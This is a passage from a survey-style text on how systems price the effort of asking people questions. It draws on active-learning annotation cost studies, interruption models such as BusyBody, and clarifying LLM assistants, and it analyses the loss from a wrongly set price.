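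| What the robot asks for | Assigned cost | Dividing by the cost | Dividing by its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Correction | 15 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Choice between two | 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The logarithm shrinks the differences between the costs, so the robot asks for more demonstrations than it would if it divided by the costs themselves. It also makes the choice of query depend on the unit of cost. Suppose a demonstration would give 1.6 bits and a judgement 0.9. With the costs in the table, the judgement scores higher, 0.56 against 0.53. In a unit ten times smaller, the costs would be 200 and 50, and the demonstration would score higher, 0.30 against 0.23. Dividing by the cost itself would give the same ranking in any unit. The logarithmic score is also undefined for a cost of exactly 1, because the logarithm of 1 is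 zero.

When every kind of question had the same cost, the robot asked for a demonstration first in three of the four test problems and then mostly for choices between two movements. With the assigned costs, it asked for more yes-or-no judgements. On average, it learned more for a given total cost than robots that used only one kind of question or followed a fixed order.

However, that total uses the same assumed costs, and a program played the teacher. Fitzgerald and colleagues present the costs as an example and plan user studies. They also point out that the program always gave the best possible answer, while real people make mistakes whose effect depends on the kind of question. A mistaken yes-or-no judgement may tell the robot the opposite of what the person meant, but a clumsy demonstration can still be useful. The question with the lowest cost may therefore also be the most harmful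 to get wrong.

### Whether the choice of measure changes the questions

The simplest way to test whether seconds measure effort would be to time people's answers and ask for a workload rating after each one. Banerjee and colleagues asked for ratings but don't report answering times, and Li and colleagues fixed the answering time, so neither study gives a correlation between seconds and reported workload. Both do give some indication of when the choice of measure matters.

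Whether effort is measured in time or workload probably matters little when the questions are all alike. In the test with the real feeding robot, the robot that weighed the gap against workload asked 42% fewer questions than the one that always asked, and reported workload rose 46% less. Counting the questions would have given nearly the same result as the survey. Dong and colleagues penalize a conversation for the user's "cognitive load", which for them includes both time and effort. Their fixed penalty per question is a reasonable stand-in for both, because every question comes with a set of answers to choose from. With similar questions, the penalty mainly determines when to stop asking, and a developer can set it in seconds or in workload.

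The measure matters more when the system chooses between kinds of question. Drawing a box, choosing from a list and explaining a failure differ in how much time, typing and thought they take, and the quickest may not require the least typing or thought. When Fitzgerald and colleagues changed the costs from equal to unequal, the robot asked for different kinds of answer. Costs based on measured times could also have led to different choices from costs based on a survey.

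Users may also prefer a method that considers more than efficiency. *IQA* (2020) describes a system that answers questions from structured data and asks the user to confirm what the words in the question refer to. Users were more satisfied when the system used a strategy called Option Gain than when it optimised only for efficiency. They also succeeded more often in building the query they intended, so their higher satisfaction may be due as much to better results as to easier questions.

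## Whether each person needs a separate price

People differ in speed, skill and patience, so a price that suits the average person is too low for someone slow or busy and too high for someone who answers quickly and doesn't mind questions. Separate prices could correct for this, but a system learns the right price for someone mainly by asking them questions, and those questions use up some of the effort that a better price would save.

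A separate price for each person affects whom to ask and when to stop, but it changes the order of the questions only if people are slow at different things. Suppose one annotator labels the contract from the earlier example in 60 seconds and the email in 5, and a colleague takes twice as long over both. The benefit per second of the colleague's time is half as high for each item, so the learner ranks the two items in the same order for both people. But at a price of 0.003 per second, labeling the contract has a net value of 0.12 if the faster annotator does it and −0.06 if the colleague does.

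### Guessing the speed of a new annotator

A project could spend less on learning about each annotator if it could guess their speed from facts it already has. Arora, Nyberg and Rosé (2009) tried this with 20 students and instructors in *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment*. Each person marked 25 film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages supporting their judgement. Four people labelled each review, each taking 165 seconds on average. Their times for the same reviews had an average correlation of 0.39, slightly higher than Settles and colleagues found for sentences, so a review that was slow for one person was often not slow for another.

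The researchers predicted the times from the length of the review, the number of passages highlighted and the annotator's fluency in English, scored from 1 to 3, with 3 for native speakers. They tested each model only on people whose times it had not seen. Fitted to all the data, the formula was

time = 88 + 0.021 × (characters) + 16.6 × (passages) − 41.8 × (fluency score).

For a review of 4,000 characters with five highlighted passages, it gives 130 seconds for a native speaker and 213 for someone with the lowest score.

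| What the model uses | Correlation with actual time | Typical error in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.36 | 104.5 |
| Length and fluency | 0.40 | 109.9 |
| Length and passages | 0.55 | 90.3 |
| Length, passages and fluency | 0.63 | 88.4 |

Adding fluency to a model that used length and number of passages cut the error by only 2%, which was not statistically significant. The number of passages is available only after the annotator finishes, unless the project asks for a fixed number. Without the number of passages, adding fluency to length raised the error.

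The fluency score may be part of the problem. Native speakers were faster on average than the others in every group that included them, but Arora and colleagues found no reliable difference between people who scored 1 and people who scored 2. Yet the formula assumes that both steps on the scale save the same 42 seconds. With only 20 people, the study is weak evidence against using facts about the annotator, but it shows that an obvious fact about a person can be a poor substitute for that person's own times.

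### One selection method, two annotators

People can also differ in which questions are worth asking them. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) timed two linguists as they labelled the grammatical role of each morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) in texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One was an expert who had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a closely related language. The other had no experience of Uspanteko and used a dictionary.

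The researchers compared three ways of choosing clauses: in text order, at random, and by picking those the model was least sure of. In half of the conditions, the program also suggested labels. The table shows how much each combination reduced the model's error over the first 12,500 seconds of work (about three and a half hours), compared with the same person working in order without suggestions.

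| How the program chose clauses | Suggested labels | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| At random | No | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| At random | Yes | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Least sure | No | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| Least sure | Yes | 14.5% | 11.2% |

The expert did best when the model chose the clauses it was least certain about and suggested labels for them, but this was one of the non-expert's worst combinations. The model's suggestions are most likely to be wrong on those clauses, and someone new to the language will find the errors hard to notice. Baldridge and Palmer describe random choice with suggestions as the non-expert's best condition, although choosing the least certain clauses without suggestions did slightly better on this measure.

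Counting labels would have hidden how much the two annotators differed. They looked about equally effective per morpheme when they worked in order without suggestions, but the expert averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme and the non-expert 8.0. The non-expert's best method seemed to beat the expert's when the researchers measured effort in morphemes, but it was clearly worse when they measured effort in time.

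Speed alone doesn't show whose labels give better value for the time spent, either. The non-expert agreed with the original annotation more often than the expert in five of the six conditions, probably because he took more care. But the expert had changed her analysis of the language since then, which lowered her score, and she was more consistent when the same clause came up twice (88% against 82%). With one person at each level of experience, the study can't separate expertise from other differences between the two. But it supports the researchers' advice to adapt both the selection and the suggestions to the individual, and to compare the speed and accuracy of several annotators as they work.

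### Choosing whom to ask

When several people could answer, the system can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Unlike standard active learning, *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) allows for several annotators who may not answer, may be wrong and may charge different prices. Its method chooses an annotator and an example together to get the most useful labels within a fixed budget. In most of the paper's tests, this did better than relying on a single imperfect annotator.

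Suppose a correct label is worth 10. A specialist charges 4 and always answers correctly, so each unit of money buys 2.5 units of value. A student charges 2 per request, whether or not they answer, and answers 60% of the time. If the student's answers are always right, each unit of money buys 10 × 0.6 / 2 = 3, and the student is the better choice. If only 80% of the answers are right, and a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average, so each unit of money buys 6 × 0.6 / 2 = 1.8 and the specialist is better. The student may still be better for easy examples, so the best annotator can change from one example to the next.

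This calculation needs three numbers for each person, and none of them are known for new annotators. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* presents a method that starts with no knowledge of individual annotators, estimates a range for each one's accuracy from their answers, and selects those who seem most accurate. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* treats the process as planning under uncertainty. The system estimates how likely its labels are to be correct, and weighs the price of each new label against the value of having correct ones.

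Choosing by price also decides who does the work. If one of two unpaid colleagues answers faster and complains less, a system with separate prices will send that colleague most of the questions. Unlike a paid annotator, the colleague gets more interruptions and no money for the extra work. A single price for everyone avoids this, but the system will sometimes ask the wrong person.

### Learning when someone is busy

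How disruptive an interruption is also varies from person to person because it depends on what they are doing at the time. BusyBody, a program described by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004), asks computer users whether they are busy and uses their answers to build a separate model of this for each user. A small window appears with a chime and two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users decide how many of these questions they will accept per hour, and can switch them off for an hour or a day.

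The program links each answer to a record of what was happening on the computer, such as which application was in use and how often the user had switched windows. It also records the time, the user's calendar, their location and whether it detects a conversation. It learns from these records to predict the probability that the user is busy. The user supplies the cost of an interruption when busy and when not busy, which can be the dollars they would pay to avoid it. To get the price, the program weights the two costs by the probability of each state, as in the earlier pop-up example.

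One user in the study set the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and zero when not. If the model estimates a 70% chance that this user is busy, a message is worth showing at once only if seeing it now rather than later is worth more than 70 cents.

Four people used the program for several weeks. The researchers trained each person's model on 80% of their cases and tested it on the rest.

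| Participant | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | 2,365 | 87% |
| Leader of a software team | 789 | 70% |
| Developer | 1,449 | 85% |
| Developer | 470 | 71% |

The two people with the most cases have the most accurate models, as one would expect if personal models need a lot of data. But the sample is only four people, and the researchers don't report how often each person was busy. A model that always predicted "busy" would be 85% accurate for someone who is busy 85% of the time.

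Participants had some of the best predictors in common. The application in use was the best predictor for three of the four, while for the program manager it was the number of windows visited in the last five minutes. Recent switching between windows mattered for everyone. This overlap suggests that data from other users could improve a new user's model before it has much data of its own, and Horvitz and colleagues built this into the program. It begins with a ready-made model and gives more weight to the personal one as the user's cases accumulate.

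A larger study shows how many questions a personal model needs. In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) gave 37 people one of four versions of BusyBody for two weeks. One version asked at random. Another asked only when a question had a positive net value, and could set aside old answers and bring them back when the user's situation changed. The random version asked an average of 256 questions per person, and its models were 66% accurate. The selective version asked an average of 36, almost all in the first week, and its models were 70% accurate.

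This study used the same prices for all users, $2 for a question when they were busy and $1 otherwise. At those prices, the selective version's questions cost each person roughly $53 of attention, and the random version's about $443. A system that chooses its questions well can therefore learn when a particular person is busy with fairly little of their attention, but 36 questions is still far more than an assistant could ask someone who uses it once to book a flight. Users of the selective version also rated it less annoying, 4.9 out of 10 against 7.4 for the random version, although the researchers sent everyone two extra random questions an hour for testing.

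### Assistants that adapt to the user

Researchers have recently trained language-model agents to treat users differently. In most of this work, the researchers specify how users differ, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an agent a deliberately vague version of a coding or research task. The agent can question a user simulated by another language model, which has the precise version. Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences about how the agent should interact, such as wanting no questions.

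The simulator sorts questions by the effort of answering them. A question the user can answer from the precise version counts as low effort. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward if the user has to think about a question and then say they don't know, and 0.5 if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting code. These penalties are the same for all 20 kinds of user. The reward also adds 0.05 when the agent follows the user's preference and subtracts points when it doesn't. The agent therefore learns to act on fixed penalties for effort and a rule for each user, and doesn't estimate how much a question burdens a particular person.

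The test scores show that a shared price can't replace individual preferences. When the task was to find the parts of a program that needed changing, the fully trained agent followed the user's preference in 89% of the sessions in which it asked something. An agent trained without the preference reward found the right code about as well but followed the preference in 47%. But the fully trained agent did worse on the shared measure of effort, keeping its questions low-effort in 76% of sessions, against 87% for the other agent. Sun and colleagues report that the benefits of training carried over to preferences the agent hadn't encountered and to real users on coding tasks.

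An agent may also respond to a description of the user without any special training. *LHAW (2026)* told a language-model agent that its user was either a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer questions or an executive whose time was more valuable. With the supervisor, the agent reached 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks and gained 0.09 percentage points per question. With the executive, it reached 56% and gained 0.13 points per question. The agent was evidently more selective with the executive, but the gain per question would probably rise for any agent that asks fewer questions, since the most useful ones tend to come first. As with the budgets that users can set in REVOIR, someone has to tell the agent how valuable the user's time is.

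Another option is to leave the price open and report the value at which the decision would change. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of an agent's questions with the same formula for everyone. Each question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. Users differ in λ, the amount of task reward they would give up to save one unit. The paper reports the λ at which two ways of asking are equally good, so that users with a higher λ can choose the one that asks less. It doesn't try to learn each user's λ.

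Their average results for customer-service tasks, with both scores on scales of 0 to 100, illustrate how this works.

| Agent | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks without a limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Asks at most one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Also checks each question against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 |

Limiting the questions lowers reward by 4.7 points and cost by 15.8 points, so it is better for anyone who values a point of cost at more than about 0.3 points of reward. The extra check becomes worthwhile above about 0.47 points. The assistant only needs to know which of these three ranges a user falls in, which is much easier to find out than an exact price, and it could ask once.

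Part of the cost is also common to most people. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and they agreed with the formula about which one took more effort in 75% of cases, excluding ties. People who agree on this can still disagree about how many extra questions a good result is worth.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

A system can start with the average price for everyone and move towards a separate price for each person as answers arrive. Statisticians call this partial pooling. BusyBody follows the same idea by mixing a ready-made model with a personal one.

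Suppose that people take 30 seconds on average to answer a certain kind of question. Individual averages vary around this with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and one person's answers vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 15. A new user's first three answers take 48 seconds on average. This may be a slow person, or an ordinary person who happened to get three slow questions. If both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the best estimate gives the user's own average a weight of

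n / (n + 15²/10²) = n / (n + 2.25),

where n is the number of answers. With three answers the weight is 3/5.25 = 0.57, and the estimate is 30 + 0.57 × 18, or about 40 seconds. The table shows how the estimate would change if the user's average stayed at 48. The last two columns give typical errors in seconds.

| Answers | Weight on the user's own average | Estimate | Error of the estimate | Error of the user's own average |
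|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.31 | 35.5 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 40.3 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 44.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 46.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

After one or two answers, an estimate based only on the user's own times is worse than using 30 seconds for everyone. From the third answer on, it is better, but the pooled estimate is better than both. By 30 answers, pooling hardly matters. The weight given to the user's own times depends on how much people differ from each other compared with how much each person varies. If the standard deviation between people were 30 seconds instead of 10, three answers would get a weight of 0.92, and the system could treat users separately almost from the start.

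Facts about the user can improve the starting estimate. If native speakers usually take 25 seconds and others 35, the system can start with the usual time for the user's group and adjust it as the user answers. A bad starting estimate does less harm here than in a fixed formula, because each answer reduces its influence.

Real answering times are less regular than those in the example. Three answers of 20, 22 and 102 seconds also average 48, but the last probably includes an interruption. The system should limit the influence of such times, for instance by averaging the logarithms. It also needs earlier users' data to estimate the two kinds of variation.

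An estimate of a person's answering time may also take longer to correct when it is too high than when it is too low. If a person takes 30 seconds and the system estimates 40, it skips some questions and so records fewer answering times. If it estimates 20, it asks more questions and soon corrects the estimate.

### What silence and delay can show

The system can measure how long a person takes to answer from questions it had reason to ask anyway. Patience is harder to measure, because a log of answers doesn't record how the person felt about being asked. Silence or a slow reply isn't a reliable sign of annoyance, because the person may be away from the screen, have missed the question or be looking something up.

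Suppose a question annoys a user 20% of the time. The user ignores 60% of the questions that annoy them and 30% of the others, for unrelated reasons. Silence then raises the probability that the question was annoying from 20% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or one third. Silence is stronger evidence if the system can tell that the user is at the computer. The user might then ignore only 5% of the questions that don't annoy them, and silence would raise the probability to 75%.

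BusyBody's window closes after 60 seconds, and the researchers counted a missing answer as "busy" only if the person was using the computer or talking at the time. This is sensible, but it still puts an assumption into the training data, because someone who is reading at the computer and doesn't notice the window is labeled busy. Wang and colleagues assumed the opposite in their model of the procurement manager, who fails to answer only because they are unavailable. Their agents can keep the question pending without learning anything about the manager's patience.

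An assistant that takes every silence as annoyance raises the person's price and asks less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that it was wrong. If it instead takes every silence as absence, it may repeat the question to someone who has already decided to ignore it.

Delay is just as ambiguous. A slow reply may come from someone who resents the question or from someone who thinks it deserves a careful answer. A quick reply may come from someone who just wants to close the window. Moods unrelated to the system also affect how annoying a question is. One participant in Kapoor and Horvitz's study explained: "if I'm less stressed or anxious in general, the probe becomes less annoying". If an assistant raised this person's price after a bad week, the price would be too high once the stress had passed.

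A decline button gives clearer evidence than silence. When a user tells BusyBody to stop asking for an hour, the program can treat questions as unwelcome for now without changing the user's long-term price.

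## What happens when the price is wrong

Whether a system uses one price for everybody or learns a separate price for each person, the price will often be somewhat wrong. In the travel example, the error did harm only if it moved the price across 0.3, the value of the only question available. A system that considers many questions will meet some whose value lies between the true price and the price it uses, and it will decide wrongly whether to ask them. Its loss depends on how common those questions are and how far apart the two prices are.

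### How the loss grows with the error

Let v be the value of information of a question, c the true price of the effort of answering it, and p the price the system uses. The system asks when v is greater than p, but it should ask when v is greater than c. If p is too high, it skips questions with values between c and p and loses v − c on each. If p is too low, it asks questions with values between p and c and loses c − v on each. It treats every other question correctly.

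To get the average loss, let f(v) be the density of the values, which describes how common questions of each value are. For a price that is too high,

loss = ∫ (v − c) f(v) dv, with v running from c to p.

For a price that is too low, c − v replaces v − c and v runs from p to c. If f hardly changes between the two prices, both integrals come to

loss ≈ f(c) × (p − c)² / 2.

The loss grows with the square of the error in the price, because doubling the error doubles both the range of question values where the system decides wrongly and the average loss within that range. A small error does little harm, since it affects only questions whose value almost equals the effort of answering them.

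If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f is 1 and the formula is exact for any price in that range. A system with the right price gains (1 − c)²/2 per question it considers, and a system with the wrong price p loses a fraction ((p − c)/(1 − c))² of that gain.

| True price | Price used | Share of the best achievable value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6% |
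| 0.6 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 225% |

Halving or doubling a price of 0.2 does little harm because most questions are worth asking at either price. At 0.6, only 40% of the questions are worth asking, and those have little net value, so a few bad decisions cancel most of the gain.

Setting the price too high can lose at most 100% of the net value available at the true price, because at worst the system never asks and has a net value of zero. Setting it too low can lose more. For example, if the true price is 0.6, a system that uses any price below 0.2 does worse than one that never asks. Capping the number of questions limits this loss, and so does letting the user refuse. Dong and colleagues argue that users should be able to decline questions or tell the assistant to go ahead without an answer, even when the assistant calculates that asking is worthwhile.

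### Errors that differ from question to question

A price that is right on average can still be wrong for nearly every question. The times Settles and colleagues recorded vary so much that a system charging the average would overcharge for some questions and undercharge for others.

Suppose half of the questions have a true price of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, but the system charges 0.2 for all of them. If values are again spread evenly and unrelated to price, the system loses 1.5% of the best achievable value. If the true prices are 0.3 and 0.9 and the system charges 0.6, it loses 36%, although the prices vary by the same proportion. A price model that could tell the two kinds of question apart would therefore help very little in the first case and a great deal in the second. Before building one, a project could compare the average price with the value of a typical question.

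The system also has to estimate v, and the rule depends only on the difference between v and p. Overestimating the value of every question by 0.1 therefore leads to the same decisions as setting the price 0.1 too low. An assistant with the right price can still ask too often if it overestimates the value of the answers.

### Multiplying every cost by the same factor

Some mistakes multiply every cost by the same factor, such as timing annotators only in their slow first session. These mistakes don't change a ranking by benefit per second, but they can change the result when cost is subtracted from benefit. The table uses the contract (60 seconds, improvement 0.3) and the email (5 seconds, improvement 0.2) again, at a price of 0.003 per second.

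| Recorded times | Contract, per second | Email, per second | Contract, net value | Email, net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.185 |
| Both halved | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.193 |
| Both doubled | 0.0025 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Email's time ten times too long | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

If both time estimates are half their true values, subtraction ranks the contract first. If both are double, the learner stops when it runs out of emails, although each contract would still bring a true net value of 0.12. The ratio ranks the email first in both cases. It can go wrong only when the error affects the two items differently, and even then the email stays first until its time is overestimated by a factor of eight relative to the contract's.

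A limit on total time gives the same protection if the system measures the time people actually spend. If all the predicted times are double the actual times, a program that adjusts the shadow price until measured time matches the budget will settle on half the price and choose the same questions. But if the program fills the budget using predicted times, it will send the annotator only half an hour of work for every hour paid.

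Neither protection helps an assistant deciding whether to ask its one remaining question. It has no other questions to rank and may be far from any limit, so it relies entirely on the price being right.

### Counting the wrong thing in labelling projects

The most common pricing mistake in labelling is to count something other than effort. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of active learning for language tasks that a comparison of selection methods may come out differently if cost is measured another way. They cite Haertel and colleagues' 2008 study of annotation costs and later work by Bloodgood and Callison-Burch and by Chen and colleagues.

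By the formula that Haertel and colleagues later used to simulate annotators, a 40-word sentence takes 1.47 times as long as a 20-word one if both have two wrong tags. Counting labels treats the two as equal effort, and counting words treats the long one as twice the effort. If the long sentence is 1.3 times as useful, a learner that counts labels picks it first, although the short one is more useful per second. If it is 1.7 times as useful, a learner that counts words picks the short one first, although the long one is more useful per second. A method that favours long sentences will therefore look better than it is in a study that counts labels, and worse than it is in a study that counts words.

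This kind of error affects the choice of method for a whole project, and the project's managers may never discover it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real active learning process usually can't be repeated, so managers can't rerun it with a better measure and compare the results. They say recorded time is probably the best measure of cost, and ideal where other counts are hard to compare, as when managers choose between labelling examples and writing rules.

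A price can also leave out part of the work. A person who labels only the uncertain words in a sentence still has to understand the words around them, and jumping between contexts may add reading time. A price per labelled word leaves that reading out. This may be one reason Tomanek and Hahn reported a smaller saving from labelling only the uncertain words when they counted seconds than when they counted tokens.

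A price can also leave out the time that annotators may spend waiting while the model retrains and scores the pool. If the annotator waits w seconds after every label, the contract takes 60 + w seconds and the email 5 + w, so the contract has the higher benefit per second once w exceeds 105. Adding the same wait to every time changes the ratios between the times, whereas multiplying every time by a constant doesn't. Zhang and colleagues list ways to shorten the wait, such as requesting labels in batches, scoring only a sample of the pool, or choosing the next examples with a slightly outdated model.

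### Why too high a price hides its own error

When the price is too low, the system asks more questions and records more response times, so it can soon correct the price, as it can with an estimate of how fast a person answers. Users may also decline to answer or complain.

If the price is too high, the system may never ask. For example, when answers are worth between 0 and 1, a system that charges 1.2 per question asks nothing. Its records then contain no answering times that could show the price is wrong, and a developer who looks for annoyed users will find none. The lost value appears only as worse results, such as wrong bookings, which may have many other causes. If users correct these mistakes, the corrections show that an answer would have been valuable, but not how little effort it would have taken.

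A system that moderately overestimates the price can still correct itself. If it charges 0.4 when the true price is 0.2, it still asks 60% of its questions and can learn from the answers. An overestimate is most likely to last when each kind of question has its own price. Suppose a user's phone rings while they are answering an assistant's first open-ended question, and the reply takes four minutes. The assistant may conclude that such questions are never worth asking and use only yes-or-no questions from then on. If the user had happened to answer in five seconds, the assistant would have asked more open-ended questions and found out that they usually take thirty. Over many users, the errors that last will mostly be overestimates.

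The remedy is to occasionally ask a rejected question, preferably one that only just failed. Suppose the price is 0.4 and a question is worth 0.35. If the price is right, asking loses 0.05. If the true price is 0.2, asking gains 0.15, and the time the person takes to answer can lower the price for later questions. A question worth 0.05 would provide the same information but lose 0.35 if the price were right. Averaging in other people's times also helps, because a single slow answer then has less weight.

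### An assistant that knows the price but overvalues the answers

Researchers can test an assistant at several prices in two ways. They can tell it the correct price each time to see whether it adapts, or give it one price and score it at another to measure the loss from a wrong price. Dong and colleagues did the first with the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, using their game of ten animals to guess and one disease to diagnose. At each price, they retuned the competing methods, choosing the best settings from nine options.

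| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The method led at costs up to 0.05 but fell behind at 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20, the best alternative was never to ask. An assistant that knows the cost and values answers correctly asks only when the expected improvement is greater than the cost, so on average it can't do worse than one that never asks. The method's lower score at 0.20 therefore suggests that the language model overestimated how much the answers would help.

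This kind of overestimate does no harm when the cost of asking is below the answer's true value. If the model estimates an answer's value at 0.25 and the true value is 0.1, the assistant is still right to ask at a cost of 0.05 but loses 0.1 by asking at a cost of 0.2. The same faulty estimates can therefore produce a lead at the low-cost end of the table and a deficit at the high-cost end.

The exact size of the deficit is uncertain. An appendix to the paper reports a score of 0.70 for never asking in this game, which would widen the gap at a cost of 0.20 to 1.66. It also reports scores for the method of 7.38 at a cost of 0.01 and 4.05 at 0.05, about one point lower than in the sweep. Because the two sets of results for the method differ that much, a gap of 0.9 is not strong evidence on its own, although the gaps at the two highest costs are in the same direction.

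### An assistant given a price five times too high or too low

The same appendix comes close to directly testing a wrong price, although the paper doesn't present it that way. It lists the method at two settings, 0.01 and 0.05, which appear to be the prices the researchers gave the assistant, and scores each at both costs. If so, the results show what happens when the assistant's price is five times the true one or a fifth of it.

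| Model and task | True cost 0.01, right price | True cost 0.01, price five times too high | True cost 0.05, right price | True cost 0.05, price five times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, guessing game | 14.14 | 13.97 | 9.07 | 9.10 |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Gemini, guessing game | 7.38 | 6.01 | 4.05 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, flights | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
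| Gemini, shopping | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Setting the price too high lowered the score in all six cases, by up to 19%. Setting it too low lowered the score in four cases, by at most 9%, and raised it slightly in the other two. Most of these losses are small for a fivefold error.

The loss formula helps explain the differences between the two models in the guessing game. GPT-4.1 asked 11.8 questions per animal at the low price and 11.5 at the high one, so it evidently gave few questions a value between 0.01 and 0.05. In the formula, f was close to zero in that range, so the price hardly mattered. Gemini asked 8.5 questions per animal at the low price and 4.2 at the high one. At the high price, its correct guesses fell from 28% to 15% of the animals and its correct diagnoses from 55% to 50%.

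In the flight task with GPT-4.1, an assistant whose price was too low beat one with the right price. It estimated that each extra question it asked would be worth between 0.01 and 0.05, but they turned out to be worth about 0.10 each. A likely reason is that a one-step rule undervalues questions that are useful only in combination, and a price that is too low partly makes up for this. The differences are small and the paper's figures are rounded, but a developer who tunes a price for the best score may likewise be correcting some other fault, and the resulting price may then be a poor measure of the user's effort.

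### Word budgets and an inattentive user

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how well REVOIR, their clarifying assistant, suits people who dislike questions to different degrees. They scored each method by the correctness of its answer minus α times the number of questions and corrections, and varied α. At each α, they compared REVOIR at its best word budget with every other method at its best setting. REVOIR scored highest at every α above 0.008 when the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and at every α above 0.002 when the user could correct the answer.

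The researchers picked the best budget for each α after the runs, so this sweep shows that a good budget exists but doesn't measure the loss from a bad one. The table gives that loss, calculated from the paper's results for each budget, for the small model Llama-3.1-8B when the answer ended the conversation. The small budget lets the assistant send 100 words and the user write 50 per message at no charge, and the large budget raises these limits to 400 and 200.

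| Loss per question (α) | Small budget | Large budget | Answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.495 |
| 0.02 | 0.498 | 0.442 | 0.495 |

The assistant asked 1.9 questions per conversation with the small budget and 5.6 with the large one. A user who hardly minds questions loses about a quarter of the benefit of asking if the budget is too small. For a user with an α of 0.01, the large budget removes nearly all the benefit. At 0.02, it does worse than answering at once by about 0.05, while the small budget beats answering at once by only 0.003. This matches the formula, in which setting the price too low can lose more than the questions could gain. The measure of correctness is somewhat noisy, since it doesn't rise steadily with the budget, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

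A wrong budget does less harm when the user can correct the answer. With corrections allowed, questions and corrections together totaled 2.2 to 4.1 across the budgets, because REVOIR relied on corrections and asked fewer questions even when questions carried no penalty. At an α of 0.02, the large budget scored 0.034 below the small one with corrections and 0.057 below it without them.

The researchers also tested REVOIR with an inattentive user. In 20% of the turns that called for a clarification, the simulated user replied with something like "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's own model of the user didn't allow for. The price stays the same in this test, but ignoring the useless replies has a similar effect to setting it too low. If a fifth of the questions bring no information, a question is worth about 80% of what the assistant expects, so the assistant should ask only when its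 estimate is above 1.25 times the price. Leaving the estimate uncorrected is like using a price 20% too low. At the highest rate tested, 90% useless replies, the price is in effect a tenth of what it should be.

With 20% dismissive replies and no corrections, REVOIR had the highest correctness of any method compared, on both sizes of Llama model. When the user could correct the small model, REVOIR's correctness came within 0.004 of that of the version that asks questions to reduce uncertainty, and it asked about half as many. At higher rates of dismissive replies, the methods that leave the decision to the language model's own reasoning got visibly worse, while REVOIR and the uncertainty-reducing version did not. However, the correctness score doesn't account for conversation length, so it can't show the main harm from overvaluing questions, which is that the user has to deal with ones that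 lead nowhere.

### Wrong inputs to the price of shared attention

For 144 sets of four tasks, Wang and colleagues deliberately used wrong estimates to build two policies, one that uses pairwise prices and one that ignores congestion. They then calculated each policy's cost under the true values. The table shows how far each cost was above the lowest possible cost.

| What the policy assumed | Pairwise prices, mean gap | Pairwise prices, largest gap | Ignores congestion, mean gap | Ignores congestion, largest gap |
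|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.10% | 1.76% | 1.51% | 14.19% |
| Answer half as likely to be in the records | 0.64% | 5.79% | 4.02% | 33.04% |
| Answer 1.5 times as likely to be in the records | 0.67% | 9.29% | 0.99% | 12.82% |
| Searches three-quarters as likely to succeed | 0.70% | 5.57% | 2.44% | 19.08% |
| Manager available 0.2 less often | 0.74% | 10.26% | 0.53% | 5.79% |
| Manager available 0.2 more often | 0.17% | 1.76% | 2.27% | 18.33% |

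Wrong inputs raised the mean gap for pairwise prices from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the largest gap for any set of tasks to about 10.3%. The mean gap would probably satisfy a company that runs one set of agents every day, but it might not satisfy one that depends on a single set of tasks.

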